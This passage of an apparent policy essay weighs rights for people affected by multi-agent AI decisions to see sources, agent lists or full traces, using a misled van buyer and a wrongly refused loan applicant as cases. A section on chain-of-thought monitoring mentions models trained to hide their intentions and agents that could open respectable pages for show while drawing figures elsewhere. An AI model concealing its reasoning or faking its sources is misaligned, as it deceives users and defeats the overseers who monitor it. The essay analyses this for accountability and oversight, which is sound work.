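| To have an independent expert inspect the record | A finding on why searcher B used an old page | A finding on whether the bank or the search firm mishandled the date of birth |

A company could grant any of these without the others. For example, it could name every agent and show none of their sources.

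A right means that the company must provide the information even when it would rather not. Many products already show some of it voluntarily, but a company can stop at any time, as happened when file names disappeared from Claude Code's display.

The buyer chose the product, asked the question and could ignore the advice, while the courier applied for a loan but didn't choose the bank's agents and couldn't ignore their decision. Other people have interests too, including the person who actually owes the 9,000 euros and may not want the courier to know.

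### Reasons to plan and to contest

Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* defends a right to explanation with an argument that has four premises:

1. People have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence the rules that apply to them, plan how to meet those rules, and contest mistakes.
2. This interest is strong enough to limit what institutions may do when they have power over people who can't reasonably avoid them.
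3. Opaque decisions threaten the interest, and explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Explanations don't cost decision-makers or anyone else too much.

Vredenburgh illustrates the first premise with a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to rate its teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. A teacher in that position can neither plan how to get a better rating nor show that it is wrong.

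Self-advocacy gives the courier a strong claim but the buyer a weak one, because their cases differ on the second premise. A bank sets and applies its own criteria, and a person who needs credit may have nowhere better to go. The van product has no such power over the buyer. Vredenburgh also holds that the right doesn't apply when the stakes are low. A loss of 1,800 euros matters, but the buyer could have ignored the advice or asked a dealer.

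One possible objection to the third premise is that people need only evidence that something went wrong. Vredenburgh replies with the case of Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for several low-skilled jobs that required a personality test. Every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants wouldn't have known what to do with that information. To argue that a test is unfair, they first need to know why the employer thinks it is relevant.

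To limit the burden on decision-makers, Vredenburgh argues that they owe people the general rules and the reasons for them, but usually not an explanation of how a program produced a particular output. The Australian government, for example, used an algorithm to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The algorithm assumed that people earned their income evenly over the year, which led to mistaken debt notices for many seasonal workers. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without knowing how the program had handled their own case.

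Disclosing the rule helps when the rule is at fault. The bank's rule against lending to people with unpaid debts is reasonable, but knowing it wouldn't tell the courier that an agent had found someone else's debt. Agents that plan their own steps may not follow a rule that the bank could disclose. So for agents, the argument supports showing the sources and decisive steps as well as the rules. Vredenburgh allows for this, since the duty to personalise an explanation grows with how much credit matters to people's lives.

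In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz object that self-advocacy can't justify a general right. They argue that a useful explanation must be true and independently checkable, and that meeting both conditions makes decisions less accurate when decision-makers have to discover the relevant criteria as they go. Agents often work this way, so a law that let them use only criteria stated in advance could lead to worse decisions. The objection is much weaker against a right to see sources, because showing the courier the register entry wouldn't change how the agents decide.

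### What the van buyer could claim

*Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (Kim and Routledge, 2021) makes a different argument, deriving a right to an explanation after the event from informed consent. People can't agree in advance to every use of their data because nobody yet knows what those uses will be, so their consent depends on trusting the company to explain itself later. The van buyer uploaded the courier firm's accounts and could reasonably ask what the agents did with them. The argument applies less clearly to the resale page, which has nothing to do with the buyer's data.

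People may also come to depend on a product that they are in principle free to avoid. *Dating Apps and the Right to an Explanation* (2026) argues for a limited legal right in countries where these apps have become the main way to meet partners. Users would be entitled to know, for example, whether an app needlessly prolongs their search. If most people came to rely on AI products for large purchases, the van buyer could by the same argument ask whether the product favours dealers who pay it. That question concerns the product's design, so the record of one run would probably not be enough to answer it.

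The buyer can also make the practical argument that only the company holds evidence of what happened in the run. But the company's own record may be incomplete. According to techUK (2026), decisions in public-sector AI can pass through so many vendors and subcontractors that no party can trace the whole path, and the person most affected sees the least. A right against one company would therefore achieve little unless its suppliers also had to keep and hand over their records.

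A duty to disclose might improve answers even for people who never look at the sources. Suppose the outdated resale page contributed to 5,000 answers and 1% of users opened it. About 50 people would have a chance to notice the old date, which would give the company a reason to fix the problem before anyone noticed. The effect is weaker for a mistake like the courier's, which only one person could notice. A duty also doesn't discipline anyone unless someone enforces it. Banks were years late in making their risk data traceable, and their supervisors rarely penalised them.

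### Information without power

If the bank gave the courier the full trace but no way to appeal, the courier would know exactly what had gone wrong and still wouldn't have a loan. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, call this kind of danger a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to information creates the illusion of a remedy.

Most people have little time or expertise to investigate a decision. A company could make this worse by handing over so much material that the important part is hard to find. It could also use disclosure as a defence. If the van buyer had access to the trace and didn't read it, the company might argue that the loss was the buyer's fault.

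Vredenburgh accepts that an explanation can't overturn a decision without an appeals process, but points out that the process is useless to people who don't know whether they have grounds to appeal. The proposed solution is to provide free experts and advocates. When Indiana automated welfare decisions, people received notices that cited a "failure to cooperate", whereas previously a caseworker could have told them which document or signature was missing.

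An expert who handles many cases can also notice patterns. The courier sees one refusal, but an adviser who sees 200 might notice that the search firm keeps confusing people with the same name. *Transparent to whom?* argues more broadly that holding algorithms accountable requires a critical audience.

Users' lack of power is a good reason not to rely on the full trace as their main protection, and it weakens the case for showing them a bare list of agents. There is still a strong case for showing users the decisive sources when they can appeal, and for letting an expert inspect the rest of the trace.

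### Other people's secrets

The full trace of the courier's application would show another person's debt, and perhaps their address and date of birth. The courier has good reasons to want it, but those reasons don't override the privacy of everyone whose details the agents happened to read.

A right to traces would also make it easy for imitators to collect them. A competitor could pose as 10,000 customers and request a trace as each one. Limiting each customer to a few requests wouldn't stop someone with many accounts.

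These problems rule out a general right to see the full trace. They are less serious for the sources behind a claim, because the company can show the relevant passage and remove other people's details. An expert bound to confidentiality can inspect the whole record.

Naming the companies in the chain may reveal a supplier that the seller would prefer to keep private. But the courier needs the search firm's name to know whom to ask for a correction, which seems more important. The names of individual agents matter much less, because a name like "Searcher B" doesn't help the courier find someone to contact.

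### False reassurance

A disclosure can make an answer look more reliable than it is. *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that explanation rights in EU law are a reassuring but misleading response to the mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. Vredenburgh acknowledges that a simplified account can create an illusion of understanding. In the user studies, explanations written to justify an answer led people to accept more wrong answers.

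If a company could satisfy the law with a fluent explanation written by a model, the right might leave users worse off. The law would therefore have to require evidence that people can check, such as the passage from the resale page or the register entry.

A list of agents can mislead too. "Four agents worked on this answer" sounds as if four experts agreed, although only searcher B looked for a resale value. If a company discloses the number of agents, it should also say whether any of them checked the others' work. The risk of false reassurance affects how the information should be presented, but isn't by itself a reason to reject any of the four rights.

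### Reasoning written for an audience

When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning and showed users a summary. OpenAI wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, and thought this would work only if it didn't train the model to make its reasoning acceptable to users. It also didn't want to show users reasoning from a model that hadn't been trained this way. Its other reasons included competitive advantage, which benefits OpenAI more than the public.

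Still, if companies had to show raw reasoning, they would be tempted to train models to write reasoning that looks careful and polite. Their own safety staff would then lose a useful source of evidence.

OpenAI's research supports parts of this argument. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. The coding experiment described earlier showed that training can teach a model to hide its intentions.

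The argument's weak point is the step from showing reasoning to training it, because a company could show the text and keep it out of training. That would take some care, since users who dislike the reasoning may give the answer a low rating, and training on those ratings would indirectly shape the reasoning.

Hiding a model's reasoning from users doesn't guarantee that training won't affect it, because companies can grade the reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes training runs at OpenAI in which the models that graded the work could also see the reasoning. Anthropic made a similar mistake. OpenAI concluded that its models' reasoning was still useful for monitoring, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

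This is a reasonable argument against a right to raw reasoning, and therefore against a right to the full trace. It doesn't justify hiding the sources or the tool calls. Training can't alter the record that the price guide failed to load, because ordinary software wrote it. Training could still teach an agent to open respectable pages for show and take its figures from elsewhere, so an inspector would sometimes need to rerun a search to find out which pages affected the answer.

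If inspectors punished companies for their agents' suspicious reasoning, the companies would again have a motive to train it away. It would be safer to use the reasoning as a lead and base any penalty on what the agents did.

### Checking the answer without its history

One could reply that none of this is necessary because the truth of an answer doesn't depend on how an AI produced it. The buyer can look up the resale value in a current guide, find 11,000 euros and reject the advice without learning anything about searcher B. Similarly, readers can rely on the computer check of the Navier–Stokes proof without knowing how the proof was produced.

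Users can check the answers to many factual questions themselves, which is a good reason not to demand a full trace. But a buyer who is told only "Buying saves 1,200 euros" doesn't know what to look up. If the answer depends on three main figures and each takes 20 minutes to check, checking them all takes an hour. If the sources are disclosed, the buyer can see that the resale value came from an old page and check just that figure in 20 minutes.

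Some answers are also hard to check without seeing how the agents produced them. Nobody can look up what the van will sell for in five years, so the buyer can only judge what the forecast is based on. If an agent reports that it found no safety recalls for the van, the buyer needs to know where it searched. Asking a second AI product may not help, because it could find the same outdated page.

The reply doesn't work at all for the courier, because a refusal isn't a factual claim that the courier can look up, and the courier may not suspect that the bank has found a debt. Even if the bank would have refused the loan for another reason, the courier could still object to its use of a stranger's record. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues on similar grounds against systems that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check the outputs. On this view, being able to explain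 the decision is what ultimately matters.

### Seeing and disputing a credit report

Credit reports offer some evidence of what happens when people can see the information used to judge them. The US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people, chosen to match the general public, review 2,968 of their own reports. A member of the study team helped each participant look for errors and dispute them.

| Outcome | Share of participants |
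|---|---|
| Disputed an error that might affect their credit standing | 26% |
| Had an error corrected after a dispute | about 20% |
| Saw their credit score change | about 13% |
| Had an error that could make loans or insurance more expensive | about 5% |
| Had a score change of more than 100 points | 0.4% |

*Comparison of Accuracy Studies of Credit Reports*, a handout on the Utah legislature's website, puts the share of reports with errors that could affect prices at 2.2%, because it counts reports instead of people. The two figures are compatible, since they correspond to about 65 faulty reports belonging to about 50 people.

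Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that such a right is usually superfluous, impossible to fulfil or not the best way to achieve its aims. They accept that an explanation is occasionally the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to justify a right. Costly errors weren't very rare in the credit report study, where they affected about one participant in 20, but participants found them by reading the data, without an explanation of how any lender would use it. The study therefore supports a right to see sources more than a right to a full account of the decision.

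It also shows how much help matters. The handout cites an estimate that only 1.3% to 3.9% of people who use credit disputed an item, compared with 26% in the study. The two figures may cover different periods, but such a large gap suggests that many people don't find or challenge errors on their own.

Even a formal dispute doesn't always settle the matter. In a later survey, the FTC contacted 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved. Thirty-seven now accepted that the information was correct, but 84 still thought some of it was wrong, and half of those 84 planned to give up their disputes. They may have been mistaken, but the FTC recommended that credit agencies improve how they tell people the results of their investigations.

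The comparison fits the courier better than the buyer. People usually know whether they have paid a debt, so they can recognise an error in their own file. The buyer has no special knowledge of what vans will be worth in five years and might not notice an error on the resale page.

Correcting a credit report can also prevent later mistakes, because many lenders use the same file. A trace describes one past run, and nobody should correct it, because an edited trace would no longer show what the agents did. The courier instead needs the search firm to stop linking them to the debt and the bank to reconsider the application. The buyer needs a new search. Credit agencies have procedures for handling disputes, but if the buyer disputes the figure on the resale page, it isn't clear who has to investigate.

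A credit report mostly concerns one person and has a fairly standard form, while agent traces contain material about many people and each company records them differently. The FTC's error rates for credit reports are therefore no guide to how often AI answers rely on bad sources.

### Between secrecy and full access

Relying on auditors is one of several options between keeping everything secret and giving everyone the full trace. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) modelled a regulator that can learn only a limited amount about a company's algorithm. They found that allowing only algorithms simple enough to be fully transparent is inefficient if the regulator's and company's goals differ little compared with the uncertainty about the facts. Audits after the event can help, but tools that describe an algorithm's average behaviour are generally a poor choice. An audit using such tools might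 find that a bank's agents are usually accurate but miss that they confuse people with the same name.

The table applies the main positions to the buyer and the courier.

| Position | Source | What the van buyer would get | What the refused courier would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties that rise with the stakes, with free expert help | *The Right to Explanation* | Probably nothing | The bank's rule, the reason for the refusal and help with an appeal |
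| An explanation after the event | Kim and Routledge | An account of how the product used the uploaded accounts | An account of how the bank used the application |
| Disclosure by services that people depend on | *Dating Apps and the Right to an Explanation* | Facts about the product's design, if such products become the main way to choose a van | Nothing specific, because the proposal concerns a consumer service |
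| Particular duties based on legality, fairness or trust | Cordasco and Véliz | Perhaps the sources, if the company invited the buyer to trust its research | The grounds for the refusal |
| Audits instead of full transparency | Blattner and colleagues | A better product, if the audit finds the fault | A fairer system, but perhaps no answer about this refusal |
| Better decisions as the goal | Edwards and Veale | A product that rejects outdated prices | Agents that compare dates of birth before they report a debt |

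These positions are compatible. A rule that agents must compare dates of birth would prevent many mistakes, and an explanation would help the courier contest one that still happened.

Tiered access combines several of them by giving people different amounts of information for different purposes. The most defensible version would show every user the main sources with the answer, and any important source that failed to load. The company already has this information, and showing it exposes little about other people. The buyer has a claim to it because the company presented its answer as research and invited the buyer to rely on it. This claim is weaker than the courier's, and a legislator could reasonably limit it to products sold for important decisions.

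The courier should receive the information about them that led to the refusal, the name of the search firm and a way to appeal, without first having to show that something went wrong. The bank should send the reason with the refusal, because the courier may not know enough to request the right document. If the bank and the search firm blame each other, an independent expert should be able to inspect both records. Neither the buyer nor the courier has a good claim to the full trace, as long as someone outside the companies can examine it for them.

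Inspection is expensive, so it needs a threshold. If an expert charged 2,000 euros, investigating one buyer's loss of 1,800 would cost more than the loss. But if the same resale page had misled 500 buyers, their combined loss would be 900,000 euros, and an inspection would be worthwhile. A consumer organisation or regulator could collect complaints and start an inspection when enough of them pointed to the same fault. The courier shouldn't have to wait for other complaints, because a single wrong refusal could put them out of business.
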